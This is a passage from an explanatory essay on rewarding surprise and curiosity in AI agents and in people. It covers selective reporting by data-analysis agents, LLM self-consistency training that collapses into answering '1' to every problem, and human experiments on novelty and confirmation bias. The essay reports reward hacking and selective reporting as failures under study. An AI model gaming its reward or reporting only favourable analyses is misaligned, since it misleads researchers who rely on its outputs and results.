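Further tests on the same dataset may not expose a false finding. AutoDiscovery's search returns to branches that have produced surprises, and its instructions encourage the model to try subsets of the data and new combinations of variables. A chance pattern can reappear in many of these related tests. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) similarly argues that data-analysis agents without access to new experiments mostly shuffle through hypotheses that the existing data appear to support.

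Correcting for multiple tests requires a record of every test. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated science, current systems routinely calculate p-values but don't correct for the number of tests, and typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. AutoDiscovery is better placed than most to make the correction because its search tree lists the hypotheses it tested. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) adds such a correction to agents that look for behaviours in other language models, aiming to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%.

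Selective reporting is harder to correct because it depends on what the agent would have done with different data. Suppose an agent reports an analysis only when its p-value is below 0.05, and it reports 0.04. If there is no effect, four fifths of the p-values it reports will be 0.04 or lower, so the corrected p-value is 0.8. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) estimates this selection by rerunning the agent on random parts of the data and observing how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable. Some agents are already cautious about selective reporting, but the paper concludes that their caution can't guarantee valid statistics.

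Reading the final report is a weak safeguard. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas and asked them the same questions about the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. Even so, 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

New data provide a much stronger test. Ai2 (2026), which develops AutoDiscovery, announced in August that the system had found unexpectedly strong signs of immune activity in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer. Researchers confirmed the pattern in a second group of patients and then in tumour samples in the laboratory. The case shows that the method can lead to a real finding, but not how often it does, because Ai2 chose to announce this single success and gave no count of findings that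 failed the same checks.

Researchers can also test a system on problems whose answers they already know. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) does this with simulated physics, chemistry and gene networks. Its agent keeps several competing hypotheses and chooses experiments on which their predictions differ. The agent recovered the true mechanism more often than earlier methods and with fewer experiments, but simulations leave out the noise and failures of a real laboratory.

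### Rewarding the same finding twice

Like an episodic bonus, AutoDiscovery's original reward could be earned again for old discoveries, even when they were true. The program measured the model's prior belief in each hypothesis without telling the model what the search had already found. If the search established that income predicts health, finding the same pattern among men, among women and in each age group could earn the reward for surprise again.

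*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in runs of 200 hypotheses. The original method counted an average of 85.1 surprises per run. When the model first saw the 25 most similar earlier results, the count fell by 31.8, or about 37%. Human experts also looked at earlier results and agreed that these results were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. This demonstrates that the repeated reward is a failure, but nobody appears to have measured what share of AutoDiscovery's surprises are chance results.

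Using the updated beliefs in the reward didn't help by itself. The search tested different hypotheses but found almost the same number of new surprises, perhaps because it still picked the next hypothesis at random from a prepared list. The researchers then made the search skip hypotheses if earlier results had already moved the model's belief in them by more than 0.2, and prioritize those least similar to what it had tested. These two changes increased new surprises by an average of 31%.

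But the updated beliefs rest on earlier findings, some of which may be wrong. If the search accepts a chance result early, a later analysis that repeats the mistake will look unsurprising, and one that contradicts it will look like a discovery. The contradiction might at least lead someone to recheck the first result.

### Rewarding a model for surprising itself

Curiosity bonuses can also help train models to reason. Usually, the model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program rewards those with the correct final answer. The model can settle on one style of solution too early. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a bonus for solutions to which the model assigns a low probability.

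A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. For a solution of $T$ tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$ to problem $q$, the bonus depends on the average surprisal per token,

$$B=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(o_t\mid o_{<t},q).$$

The model produces the text that surprises it, much like an agent that holds the remote control of a noisy television. It could raise $B$ without limit by writing gibberish. Dai and colleagues warn of this and cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward $r$ for the answer:

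$$\tilde r=r+\omega\min\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the cap and $\omega$ shrinks during training. With $\kappa=4$ and $\omega=1$, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.25 and a wrong answer worth −1 can earn at most −0.75, so a strange wrong answer never earns more than a right one. It is plausible that a model would write gibberish without the cap, but the researchers did not demonstrate this.

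They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The average score was 48.2% without the bonus and 50.6% with it. Scores rose by 2.5 percentage points on each of two years of the AIME, an American competition. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is less than one extra problem solved per attempt. The results don't include how much scores varied between training runs. When the bonus never faded, the average was 48.2%, the same as without the bonus, and the model's outputs kept fluctuating. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly.

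A second bonus, similar to ensemble disagreement, is the spread among several predictors' estimates of the reward a solution will earn. Each predictor is trained on part of the data. With 16 predictors, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, but with two it barely changed. The spread shrank during training and was larger on unfamiliar kinds of questions, as a measure of ignorance should be.

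The experiments also revealed a problem with *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In ordinary training, without the curiosity bonus, the model at first gave higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. Dai and colleagues call this "calibration collapse". With the bonus, the difference remained, because wrong answers given with high confidence received a smaller bonus than those given with low confidence, and so a larger penalty overall.

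In both cases, an external check of the final answer means the model can't increase its reward much by being surprising unless that answer is also right.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Other researchers removed the external check. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. Each solution received a reward of 1 if it gave that answer and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* (2025) uses the same reward for *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the questions it then has to answer.

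The method can work because correct solutions share an answer more often than wrong ones do. Suppose 12 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer, and the other 20 are spread evenly over ten different wrong ones. A single solution is right only 37.5% of the time, but the vote is right, and training makes the right answer more common. If all 20 wrong solutions instead make the same mistake, the average reward is 20/32, or 0.625. The mistaken solutions score 0.375 above the average and the correct ones 0.625 below it, so training makes the mistake more common and the right answer rarer.

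The early results were impressive. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems that weren't in them. On two of the collections, the model improved about as much as one trained with the true answers. On the third, a harder collection called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance of a model trained with the true answers. Its best accuracy was about twice the untrained model's in all three cases.

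On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with a few meaningless tokens and the answer "1". The same happened on an easier collection when training went beyond two passes through the problems. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Checking against the true answers demonstrated in these cases that the reward no longer tracked accuracy.

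The collapsed model's most frequent answer becomes the standard for judging all its answers, so it doesn't need a faulty record, unlike the agent with the missing tails. If it averages 60% agreement on real attempts, it gets a reward of 0.6 per solution, but it can get 1 by always answering "1". Its answers are then perfectly predictable, the reverse of the noisy television in terms of surprisal, and they no longer give any information about the problems.

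### When self-agreement stays stable

The collapse doesn't always happen. When Shafayat and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, it came to answer nearly every problem consistently, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model can reach full agreement by reinforcing the line of reasoning behind each answer, without learning to answer everything the same way.

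Once all 32 solutions agree, each earns the average reward, so training on that problem stops. This preserves the agreed answer whether it is right or wrong. The trained model's majority vote was only modestly better than the untrained model's. Much of the improvement in single answers may therefore come from training the model to give, in one attempt, the answer it could already have reached by majority vote.

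*Learning on the Job* (2025) reports consistent results from another group. Training Qwen3-8B on a selection of relevant practice tasks beat training it on majority votes on most benchmarks. Training on the practice tasks first and the votes afterwards gave the best results on all the mathematics benchmarks, perhaps because the practice made more of the initial votes correct.

### Keeping the vote honest

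The simplest remedy is to stop training in time. In the DAPO experiment, setting aside 1% of the problems with their true answers was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on all the other tests. This requires some true answers, though far fewer than ordinary training does.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking all the votes from the original model before training and never updating them. Peak performance was about the same, and training remained stable. Fixed votes can still be wrong and reinforce mistakes, but the model can no longer earn reward on every problem by answering "1", since that answer is rewarded only where it won the original vote.

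A third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Choosing problems on which the untrained model already agreed with itself worked without true answers, and accuracy didn't collapse during three passes. The reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to gain from a universal answer. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy might still collapse with longer training. *SelectTTRL* (2026) likewise chooses which questions to train on and leaves the reward unchanged, so if the model's samples all gave the same wrong answer to a chosen question, they would still earn full reward.

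Other recent methods change the reward or watch for trouble:

- *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the period in which the right answer loses its majority. Its method, TTRL-Guard, tracks how dominant the leading answer to each question is and how often the leader changes, and intervenes during training. It needs no true answers, but a mistake that led from the start and never lost its lead would look the same as a stable right answer.
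- *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for using the whole distribution of answers instead of only the winner. It proves that the vote carries no more information about correctness than the solutions themselves. That is true of almost any summary, and doesn't show how much the vote loses in practice.
- *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also uses the model's confidence in individual tokens. This can help only while confidence tracks correctness, and calibration collapse shows that reinforcement learning can destroy that link.
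- *TTRV* (2025) extends the voting reward to models that process images, and adds a reward for certainty. Both parts are highest when every answer is the same, so the addition doesn't remove the incentive behind the collapse.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check solutions before the vote decides the reward, so a popular wrong answer can lose to a less common one that passes the check. This addresses shared mistakes directly, but only for questions where a tool can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

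## Do people mistake surprise for learning in the same ways?

People sometimes make the same mistakes as machines. They keep returning to a random part of an environment, much as agents with a novelty bonus do, and they learn more from outcomes that support their choices than from outcomes that count against them. Other human cases look like machine failures but have different causes. Whether a case counts as a failure depends on the purpose of human curiosity.

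### What curiosity aims at

Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, argues that curiosity is a desire to gain knowledge and that the brain uses surprise as the signal for pursuing it. She compares curiosity to thirst, which relies on forebrain neurons that respond to changes in ion concentration. The purpose of thirst is to keep the body's fluids in balance, not to produce a particular reading in those neurons. Surprise works as a signal for curiosity because animals learn by correcting wrong predictions, so surprise tends to accompany a gain in knowledge. An animal that finds surprise rewarding will therefore gather knowledge, even if it has no concept of knowledge.

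In Nagel's strict sense of "knowledge", nobody can know something false, however confident they are. A surprise that leads to a false belief therefore occurs without the gain in knowledge it normally signals. She gives the example of an illusion, which can surprise someone and leave them believing something untrue.

Carruthers (2024), in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity*, objects that a desire for knowledge seems to require awareness of one's own mind, which cats and rats may lack. As Nagel describes his view, curiosity is directed at a question, such as where the food is. A cat that meets a mechanical toy is torn between treating it as a mouse and as a ball. This conflict itself signals that the toy is unknown, and the cat finds it rewarding when the conflict ends.

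Nagel replies that the conflict can end with a false answer as easily as with a true one. She finds Carruthers inconsistent on this point, because he writes in one place that knowledge properly satisfies curiosity and in another that a belief of the right form is enough. The difference matters for confirmation bias, because someone who becomes sure of a falsehood has fully satisfied their curiosity if belief is enough, but has been misled by the signal if curiosity aims at knowledge.

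*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a manuscript on Carruthers's website, also drops questions from its account of curiosity. It points out that a young rat's interest in a maze fades gradually, whereas a simple question is either answered or not. On this theory, curiosity makes actions such as approaching and sniffing attractive, and makes the learning that follows rewarding. The function of curiosity is still to produce knowledge, but the animal doesn't need to represent knowledge as a goal, just as a hungry animal doesn't need to think about nutrients. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends the older view that curiosity is a desire to know.

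These philosophers disagree about what goes on in a curious animal's mind. But on all of their accounts, the animal experiences a signal in its own brain as rewarding, and that signal can go wrong.

### Why static bores people

A screen of static contains a great deal of information, because nobody can predict or compress its pattern. But Nagel calls it unsurprising. The viewer expects no particular pattern, so none can violate an expectation.

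This is a different notion from surprisal. If each of 100 pixels is black or white with equal probability, every picture has a surprisal of 100 bits. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore gets the largest possible reward from the very screen that Nagel calls unsurprising. Nagel gives no formula, but one way to express her idea is to subtract the surprisal the viewer expected on average, $H$:

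$$\text{violation of expectation} = S(o) - H$$

For the static, this is $100-100=0$ for every picture. Nagel's lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise* (2023) cites evidence that people rate an event as more surprising the more it contradicts what they believed, which fits this idea.

The idea doesn't remove all surprise without learning, though. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. They expect an average of 0.47 bits of surprisal per flip, but a tail gives 3.32 bits, which is 2.85 more than expected. Because they know the coin's bias, the tail teaches them nothing about later flips. If people enjoy these surprising tails and barely notice the dull flips between them, a game with rare prizes could hold their attention for the same reason.

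Nagel's remark about static also doesn't match the artificial agents she uses as models, since many of them would earn a large reward from static. She cites the agents of Pathak and colleagues as an improvement but acknowledges that they can still get stuck flipping coins or changing channels.

She suggests several reasons why animals mostly avoid these traps. They rarely have an easy way to produce random events. If surprise is a reward, they should also learn to give up small surprises now for larger ones later. People may also be able to recognise from experience which kinds of surprise teach them nothing. She concedes that people sometimes get stuck flipping channels or playing pointless games.

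Some experiments suggest that people and monkeys want to know how even purely random events turn out. Nagel describes a study in which rhesus monkeys gave up some juice to learn the result of a gamble early, although they couldn't use the information. They gave up the most when the odds were close to even, which is also when the result has the highest expected surprisal. People likewise reported more curiosity about gambles with more uncertain results. A surprisal-seeking agent would behave similarly, but the monkeys were also finding out whether they would get a reward, which they cared about. A coin flip with nothing at stake would be a better test, and Nagel notes that people feel no constant urge to flip coins.

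Surprise may also not be the main trigger for human curiosity. *A Functional Approach to Explanation-Seeking Curiosity* (2020) reports three studies with 877 people in total. People's expectations about the future best predicted whether they wanted an explanation. These expectations are closer to expected information gain than to surprise at something that has already happened.

### Pens that may give a shock

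The best-known evidence that people pursue useless surprises comes from *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016). In the first experiment, Hsee and Ruan left 54 students alone with pens that were supposedly left over from another study. Half the pens gave a painful electric shock when clicked. According to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, 27 students knew which pens these were, and the other 27 knew only that some pens gave shocks. The second group clicked more pens and received more shocks.

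Another experiment gave each person all three kinds of pen: ten with red stickers that always gave a shock, ten with green stickers that never did, and ten with yellow stickers that could do either. In four minutes, participants clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green pens and 1.03 red pens. The numbers varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 3.67 for the yellow pens. Nagel points out that boredom alone doesn't explain the preference, since people who wanted variety could have alternated between red and green.

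Hsee and Ruan conclude that people want to resolve uncertainty even when they expect to suffer for it. They found the same effect with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and with photographs of repulsive insects. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than those who knew what would happen. When asked to predict their feelings before choosing, people clicked fewer pens and felt happier, Medical Xpress (2016) reports.

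The pens only superficially resemble a noisy television, because a person can learn how each one behaves. Each yellow pen either has a live battery or doesn't, and one click shows which. If half of them are live, the first click provides one bit of information, and a second click on the same pen should provide almost none. The person therefore learns something that helps predict what the pen will do next, although the knowledge isn't worth the pain.

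A closer test would use a pen that randomly gave a shock or did nothing on each click. People who kept clicking after they knew the odds would resemble a surprisal-seeking agent. The averages for the yellow pens can't show whether people would do this, because people could still learn something from each new yellow pen.

### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, used a task much closer to the noisy television. Participants moved through a network of pictures by clicking one of three disks below each picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that delayed the participant. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture from a set of fifty. At each picture in that set, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random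 picture from the set.

The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not where they were. Each person reached the same goal every time, because the researchers had arranged the network so that the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. This goal paid 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

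People who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking, because they knew better ones existed. They took longer over the later rounds and spent more of their time among the random pictures than the other groups. But their searches didn't get shorter from the second round to the fifth, whereas an ideal agent seeking information gain would have searched less and less. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random pictures, although they couldn't earn more by doing so.

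Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this. At the end, the researchers asked participants to draw the connections between the pictures. At least 75% drew any given link on the route from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route correctly.

The researchers then compared four models of the participants' choices. The models differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, information gain, surprise or nothing. Novelty fitted most people best, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

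Novelty can trap people here because there are so many random pictures. Someone who makes fifty moves among them sees each about once, while the pictures on the path come up in every round, so the random ones stay relatively rare for a long time. The same mechanism keeps an agent with a novelty bonus in front of a television with many channels, and the participants could also change the picture themselves, as if with a remote control. The match with a surprisal-seeking agent is weaker, since the surprise model fitted less well.

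Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that their models, which have about 30 parameters, summarize the data and may not reflect what people actually think. Five rounds are also too few to tell whether people would eventually tire of fifty pictures. The task may also have encouraged novelty-seeking. *Novelty is not surprise*, which reports an earlier experiment with a similar result, points out that looking in unfamiliar places is a natural way to find a hidden goal. People who had to draw the most accurate map might instead look for whatever they were most uncertain about.

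Novelty can also attract people to options they have reason to think are worse. According to *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, Gershman and Niv offered people a choice between a familiar option that paid out 50% of the time and a new one that paid out only 20% of the time. People chose the new option in more than 40% of trials, even though previous experience suggested the familiar one was better.

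### Working on a task nobody can learn

People can also detect whether they are making progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people an online game with four families of monsters. In each round, the player chose a family, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked and found out whether the guess was right. In three families, the food depended on the monster's appearance, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could do better than chance.

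Players practiced each family for 15 rounds, then chose freely among the four for 250 rounds. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play as they liked. Players choosing at random would have spent 25% of their time on each family.

| Family | Told to learn | Free to play |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 20.6% | 33.0% |
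| Random food | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The players told to learn spent more time on the family from which they could learn nothing. They expected a test on every family and hadn't been told that one was random, so it made sense to work hardest on the one they kept getting wrong, even if randomness itself didn't attract them. They also learned somewhat more overall than the free players.

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of family $i$ as

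$$U_i = w_{\mathrm{PC}}\,\mathrm{PC}_i + w_{\mathrm{LP}}\,\mathrm{LP}_i.$$

Here $\mathrm{PC}_i$ is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family, and $\mathrm{LP}_i$ is the change in that share between the earlier and later part of those rounds. The weights $w$ differ from player to player. A model that used both terms fitted better than one with either term alone for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the others.

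A player with a negative $w_{\mathrm{PC}}$ prefers whatever they get wrong most often. This preference is useful while they can still improve, but their success on the random family stays near 50%, so they remain drawn to it. An agent rewarded for prediction error gets stuck on noise for the same reason. A player guided by $\mathrm{LP}$ has a reason to leave the random family because they make no progress on it, and learning-progress algorithms are designed to resist noise in the same way.

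The players' results fit this account. Among those guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by their errors. But the researchers sorted players by how they had behaved, and players who learned quickly had more progress to follow, so the comparison doesn't prove that following progress made players learn more.

Fifteen rounds also give a very rough measure of progress. If we split them into seven and eight, chance alone will typically make the success rate on the random family differ by about 26 percentage points between the two parts. These differences average out to zero over time, but a lucky streak can look like learning. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose counting declines in performance as well as improvements. With so few rounds, that would make the random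 family more attractive, because the lucky and unlucky differences would no longer cancel.

Young children also seem to use both signals. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 four-year-olds guess where cartoon characters were hiding. The children tended to choose characters that were new to them or offered more learning progress, and the children who were more interested in learning progress learned better.

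### A feeling of insight for a false idea

People often judge an idea by how it feels. A sudden "aha" is a useful guide because it usually accompanies a correct solution. *The Dark Side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the feeling could also make an unrelated claim seem true. In the study, 300 people saw factual statements in which one word was scrambled. They rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had solved the anagram, even when the statement was false. The effect was strongest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when they also reported an "aha" feeling.

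Unscrambling a word in a statement reveals what the statement says but gives no evidence that it is true. The solver discovers the word, then transfers confidence in that discovery to the claim. In *Irrelevant Insights Make Worldviews Ring True* (2022), Laukkonen and colleagues found a similar effect for broad beliefs, such as the belief that people's core qualities are fixed. The effect occurred only when people had the insight at the same time as they saw the statement.

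This resembles the agent that opens a box at random and then treats its own choice as evidence that the prize is inside. In both cases, something irrelevant strengthens a belief. But the agent makes this mistake because it has a wrong model of what causes what, while the person apparently attaches a feeling to the wrong idea.

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) produced "aha" feelings for wrong answers in *Eliciting False Insights with Semantic Priming*. People first saw words related to a theme and then solved anagrams, some of which looked like another word on the theme but spelled something else. In two experiments with 300 people in total, participants quite often gave the wrong, theme-related answer and felt an insight, although the feeling was weaker than for correct answers.

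This case is closer to the language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves. In both, agreement with what is already in the system replaces a check against the truth, which works as long as the system is usually right. Training also made the language models' mistaken answers more common, but nobody has shown that people seek out false insights because they enjoyed earlier ones.

### Learning more from agreement

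In *Confirmation Bias in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two symbols that paid out with different probabilities, and estimated how strongly each result changed their later choices. One group of 20 saw only the result of the symbol they had chosen, and learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse. Another group of 20 also saw what the other symbol would have paid. For that symbol, they learned more from results that were worse than expected. In both cases, people gave more weight to results that supported their choice.

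Let $Q$ be a person's estimate of how often the chosen symbol pays, and let $r$ be the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The estimate changes by

$$\Delta Q = \begin{cases}\alpha_+\,(r-Q) & \text{after a win}\\ \alpha_-\,(r-Q) & \text{after a loss}\end{cases}$$

If the true probability of a win is $p$, gains and losses balance when

$$Q = \frac{p\,\alpha_+}{p\,\alpha_+ + (1-p)\,\alpha_-}.$$

With equal learning rates, $Q$ equals $p$. If wins count twice as much as losses, a symbol that pays half the time seems to pay two thirds of the time. An agent whose records of a fair coin are missing half the tails finds the same share of heads. The two faults are mathematically very similar, since giving a loss half the weight has the same average effect as forgetting every second loss.

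Now suppose one symbol pays 70% of the time and the other 30%. The person sees both results, and results that support the choice count three times as much as the others. The estimates settle around these values:

| Symbol | True probability | Estimate if the person keeps choosing the 70% symbol | Estimate if the person keeps choosing the 30% symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.44 |
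| Worse | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

Someone who starts with the worse symbol can therefore come to believe it is better, even though they see every result. If supporting results counted only twice as much, they would eventually notice the mistake and switch.

The same bias can help. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) found that simulated agents with the bias often earned more than agents without it. The bias usually exaggerates how much better the good option is, so noise is less likely to make the agent choose the worse one. In the example, the true difference between the symbols is 0.40. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.40 disturbs the comparison, the person picks the wrong symbol 16% of the time. If the person has settled on the better symbol and sees a difference of 0.75, that falls to 3%, so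 they earn more money even though their beliefs are less accurate.

The experiments leave some doubt about whether people learn unequally. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation Between Asymmetric Value Updating and Perseverance in Human Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a tendency to repeat earlier choices can look like unequal learning in the data. Even if people do learn unequally, the participants were playing for winnings, so the experiments match the biased updating seen in machines but don't show that people find it rewarding when their beliefs change.

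### When clarity ends the search

Other people can also exploit the feeling of having understood something. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people can't investigate every question forever, so they use a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get them to stop examining an idea before they find its flaws.

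Real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and explain them to others. A manipulator can design a system of ideas that makes all this feel easy. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest teacher, because the system doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, in which a single hidden plot seems to explain everything, and the simple numerical scores that bureaucracies use to measure value.

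A conspiracy theory superficially resembles the encryption device that earned an agent a large reward for compression, because a short explanation suddenly seems to make sense of many confusing events. But the key to an encrypted stream reproduces every bit, which the agent can check, while a conspiracy theory usually can't reproduce the events in any detail. An agent with a strict measure of compression would therefore give the theory little or no reward. People are fooled because they rely on a feeling of ease instead of measuring how much the theory explains.

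Nguyen's reader also behaves in the opposite way to an agent watching a noisy television, because the reader stops looking once the matter seems settled. The reader is more like the agent that has become certain of a false hypothesis. Nguyen makes a philosophical argument with examples and does not measure how often this happens. The anagram experiments support one part of the argument, since they show that a feeling of insight can make a claim more convincing without any evidence for it.

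### Do people have anything like a reset?

People don't lose their memory of visited places each day, the way an agent with an episodic bonus loses its record of them at the start of each episode. The participants who moved through the network of pictures kept their memories from one round to the next, so this kind of reset can't explain why they kept returning to the random pictures.

People do forget, however, which can make old experience interesting again. The mechanism is similar to that of catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, but people rarely forget as completely. Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the nineteenth century that he could relearn a list of syllables faster than he had first learned it, which suggests that people should also have less to discover the second time.

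Renewed interest in a familiar place can be useful too. Nagel describes rats that prefer the branch of a maze they visited less recently. She points out that the longer an animal has been away, the more likely food is to have appeared there. Hungry rats that return to their cage and find fresh bedding will explore it before they eat. Their surroundings have changed, so they have something to learn, unlike an agent that collects the same bonus for ten unchanged rooms.

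Scrolling through videos on social media may be the nearest human equivalent of a reset, and people can trigger it themselves. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their random pictures to this endless search for new videos. Each video replaces the last, much as a program generates a new level for each episode, but the viewer's memory stays intact. The surprise is empty unless the viewer learns something from one video that still holds for the next, or at least remembers something true about the world.

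## How can one test whether a surprised agent has learned anything?

An agent's reward record can't show whether it learned anything, because a discovery and a mistake can earn the same reward. To find out, a tester has to compare what the agent knew before and after an experience. Each of the five main ways to do this misses some kinds of surprise without learning.

### Predicting fresh data

The most direct test is to have the agent predict observations that it has never seen and did not choose. Suppose an agent has become convinced that a fair coin lands heads 70% of the time. Half of the fresh flips will be heads and half tails, so its average surprisal per flip is

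$$-\tfrac12\log_2 0.7-\tfrac12\log_2 0.3\approx\tfrac12(0.515)+\tfrac12(1.737)\approx 1.126\text{ bits}.$$

The true model has a loss of 1 bit per flip, 0.126 bits less than the agent's. This difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's, and it measures the error in the agent's belief regardless of how much surprise the agent recorded while forming it.

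A tester usually doesn't know the true model. With a coin this doesn't matter, because always forecasting 50% loses exactly 1 bit per flip. An agent that loses more than that predicts worse than someone who knows nothing. With other data, the tester can score the agent on the same fresh data before and after the experience. The loss due to chance is the same both times, so it cancels when the two scores are compared. The agent with the missing tails would do worse afterwards, and an agent that had watched static would show no change.

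The test needs enough data. In ten flips, a fair coin gives seven or more heads 17% of the time, and the mistaken agent then scores better than the true model. With 100 flips, the mistaken agent scores better only about 2% of the time.

The test also fails if the data come from the agent's own choices or records. An agent that measures a curve only at its two ends will predict new measurements there perfectly, even if it is wrong about everything in between. *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* used a more demanding test. It trained robots with different kinds of curiosity on 60 of 180 possible commands, then compared how well they carried out the other 120, which none of them had practised.

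Good predictions of the next observation still don't prove that an agent understands its environment. It may not know, for example, whether it can get from one place to another. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore let agents explore a small grid world without any reward and then set them a task in it or in a changed version of it. Their benchmark has 43 such worlds with three tasks each:

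- filling in the hidden part of a scene by choosing from six options
- noticing when one of the world's rules changes
- planning a series of actions that produces a given arrangement

One study tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, and people did better on all three tasks. The comparison favours people, though, because twenty people attempted each problem and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, while each model had a single attempt. More relevant here, the models often kept relying on rules they had inferred while exploring, even after recognising that new observations contradicted them.

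### Repeating an experience

A tester can also give the agent the same experience again with its memory intact. If the agent learned everything the first time, its reward should now be close to zero. An episodic bonus fails this test because it gives the full reward for the same ten rooms in every episode. One repetition isn't always enough, since a second flip of a coin of unknown bias still teaches the agent something, so the tester has to check whether the reward keeps shrinking.

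A tester can replay a recording or let the same source produce new output, and the two tests detect different failures. An agent with a novelty bonus passes the test with a recording of static because the recording soon becomes familiar, but new output shows that static still earns it a reward. A recording is better for detecting an agent that counts evidence twice. In the earlier example of seven heads in ten flips, a second reading of the record should leave the odds at 2.3 to 1. If they rise to 5.2 to 1, the agent has treated old evidence as new.

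Repetition doesn't expose a false belief, because the reward also shrinks for an agent that has settled on the wrong answer.

The test should also come late enough to reveal forgetting. Stanton and Clune warn that an agent may explore its entire environment and still end up able to perform only the skill it learned last. Hwang and colleagues describe a standard measure of this, called *backward transfer*. If $\xi_{j,i}$ is the agent's score on task $i$ after it has finished task $j$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

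$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(\xi_{T,i}-\xi_{i,i}\big).$$

Suppose an agent learns three mazes. Its score on the first falls from 0.9 to 0.5 by the end of training, and its score on the second falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Backward transfer is the average of these two changes, $(-0.4-0.1)/2=-0.25$.

People seem to use repetition to test their ideas. In the grid worlds of Warrier and colleagues, people reset the world more often than the models did in most environments, and they tended to take similar actions afterwards. The overlap between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues think people were testing hypotheses, but they acknowledge that the data don't prove this.

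### Replacing the source with noise

To find out why an agent keeps returning to a screen, a tester can replace the pictures on it with random ones of similar brightness and colour. The agent's reward will fall if it depended on a pattern in the original pictures, and stay as high as before if it didn't.

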